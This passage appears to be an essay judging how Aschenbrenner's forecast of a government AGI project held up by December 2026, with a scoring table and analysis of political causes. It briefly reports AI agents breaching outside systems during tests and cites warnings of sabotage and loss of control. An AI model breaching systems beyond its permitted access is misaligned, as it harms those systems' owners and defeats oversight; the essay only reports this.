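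It was unclear at the end of 2026 how far any of this would go. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird 2026), an opinion article from October, said that Congress and the president were still far from agreeing on the government's role in AI. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Schumer, Kuiken's former employer, was set to lead the Senate majority from January, and he had not said whether he supported a joint committee on AI.

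### Scoring the forecast

Aschenbrenner expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and elsewhere in the chapter says it will be under way by "late 26/27/28". So none of his deadlines for The Project itself has passed.

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Washington's mood turns sombre around 2026 or 2027 | An accord, three strict bills and warnings from company leaders | Mostly right so far |
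| A frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems | AI agents breached outside systems during tests | Roughly right |
| The leading laboratories merge | They remain separate and competing companies | Not met, still open |
| Congress appropriates trillions | It has appropriated nothing close to this | Not met, still open |
| Core researchers move to a secure site | No public sign of it | Not met, still open |
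| A trillion-dollar cluster goes up at record speed | Companies are building very large data centres with mostly private money | Partly under way, still open |
| The US forms a coalition of democracies | Separate chip deals, and talks with China | Moving the other way, still open |
| The government takes command | A force that oversees audits, and perhaps informal approval of new models | A small step, still open |

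Dubach reached a similar verdict in May 2026. He found that Aschenbrenner had forecast technology and infrastructure well, including the importance of electricity and of running models for longer on each problem, but had forecast politics poorly. He suggests that computing and energy follow more predictable trends than political coalitions do. His reading of The Project as full nationalisation is a little harsh, because the chapter also allows for defence contracts or a joint venture. Such contracts were growing. Anthropic signed one worth $200 million with the Defense Department, and its Claude became the first AI model approved for use on classified networks.

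But contracts alone should not count as The Project, because the Pentagon buys software from hundreds of companies and would almost certainly buy some AI anyway. A fair test requires a change that would not have happened otherwise, such as rival laboratories pooling their research under government direction.

A secret project could already exist, since the original Manhattan Project hid tens of thousands of workers. But secrecy would be harder this time, because hundreds of well-known researchers would have to leave their companies unnoticed, and Congress could hardly hide trillions of dollars, a large share of all federal spending.

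The lack of a project by December 2026 should lower confidence in the forecast only slightly. To use invented numbers, if someone in June 2024 gave The Project a 60% chance of starting by the end of 2028, with 12 percentage points of that falling before the end of 2026, the lack of a project by then would lower the probability to 48/88, or about 55%. The direction of policy is stronger evidence against the forecast. In 2025 the government loosened export controls and left AI to private companies, and in 2026 it started asking those companies to accept audits. A project could still follow quickly, as the Covid spending did, but it would be a change from the direction the government was taking.

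### What would make the forecast self-fulfilling

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His best-known example is a run on a sound bank. Depositors hear a false rumour that the bank is failing and withdraw their money, which causes it to fail.

For Aschenbrenner's forecast to be self-fulfilling in this sense, the essays must have led someone to do something they would not otherwise have done, and that action must have helped bring about The Project. An official who read the essays and then proposed what he already favoured would not count, and neither would a speech about a new Manhattan Project that had no effect on policy. The Project does not exist, so the forecast cannot have fulfilled itself yet, but the essays could have caused some steps toward it.

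Aschenbrenner expects officials to ignore arguments and trend lines until events frighten them. By that theory, his own essays should have little effect. If a project starts in 2027 because AI agents have broken into government networks, he will have been right about how Washington works, but his essays may have made no difference. For his forecast to be self-fulfilling, it would have to lead people to act before they had seen the danger for themselves.

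There is some reason to think the essays could change minds. In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that when he described The Project to friends in San Francisco, most were surprised and had never considered it. This fits poorly with an anonymous AI governance specialist's later claim that the essays repeated what everyone in the laboratories already believed. If even his friends found the idea new, the essays had more room to change minds. But he had an interest in presenting the idea as his own, and he was describing friends, not officials.

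The change of administration explains much of what the government did in 2025, even without the essays. Trump's allies were already planning military "Manhattan Projects" and fewer AI rules in the summer of 2024. Three days after taking office, Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI action plan within 180 days, and they delivered it in July. The plan favored private companies and light regulation, as his earlier promises had suggested it would. Kamala Harris might have been no more willing to start The Project, but as president she would probably have kept more of Biden's export rules.

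DeepSeek's R1 model came out in January 2025, too late to affect the recommendation but early enough to influence almost everything after it. It made the race with China seem close, which could easily account for Wright's language that spring. Schriver told Axios that the news was well timed because the administration was considering tighter export controls. By the end of the year, however, the administration had approved sales of the H200. R1 was apparently not enough to keep policy on the course Schriver wanted, and Situational Awareness, a series of essays from 2024, presumably had less influence than R1.

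Of the other possible causes, company lobbying is the easiest to test, because companies and Aschenbrenner sometimes want opposite things. Both favour more power plants and faster construction, so progress on these doesn't show who persuaded the government. Where they disagreed in 2025, the companies usually got what they wanted. Aschenbrenner wants China to have as little computing power as possible, while Nvidia wants to sell chips there. The administration allowed the H200 sales after months of lobbying by Huang, who had cultivated a close relationship with Trump. It also left the laboratories in private hands, as their owners and investors would generally prefer.

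Events in 2026 best explain the accord. The breaches by AI agents, the resignation at Anthropic and Amodei's call to slow down all came shortly before Trump signed it. The essays had been public for 27 months by then, so they can't explain why he changed his tone within a single month. Further alarm followed in early December, when US security agencies and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed advances in breaking the existing ones. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #197*, treated this as a warning that AI will gain dangerous abilities nobody had thought to plan for.

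The essays could still have affected how people understood these events. Someone who had read Aschenbrenner in 2024 might have recognised an AI break-in as the kind of warning he described and taken it more seriously. But that reader should also have been drawn to his remedy. The officials and lawmakers who responded in 2026 asked for auditors, licences, chip controls and the power to halt development. Most of these measures are favoured by people who worry that AI companies are moving too fast, rather than by Aschenbrenner.

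The route through the commission is less likely because it has more steps. It requires the essays to have caused the recommendation and the recommendation to have changed what the executive branch did. To use invented numbers, if the first had a 30% chance of being true, and the second a 10% chance given the first, the chance of both would be 3%. The second probability is unlikely to be high because the commission itself had publicly moved on to quantum computers and data.

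Aschenbrenner's vivid description of a race to superintelligence also gave critics such as Hendrycks and Tegmark a clear target, and their warnings about sabotage and loss of control may have made a crash programme less attractive. There is no more direct evidence that the forecast made a government project less likely than that it made one more likely. If a project begins in 2027 or 2028, the planning papers of the Super Intelligence Force would be a good place to look for evidence of either effect. A memo written before any new emergency that used the essays to argue for merging the laboratories would be much better evidence of a self-fulfilling forecast than another speech about the Manhattan Project.
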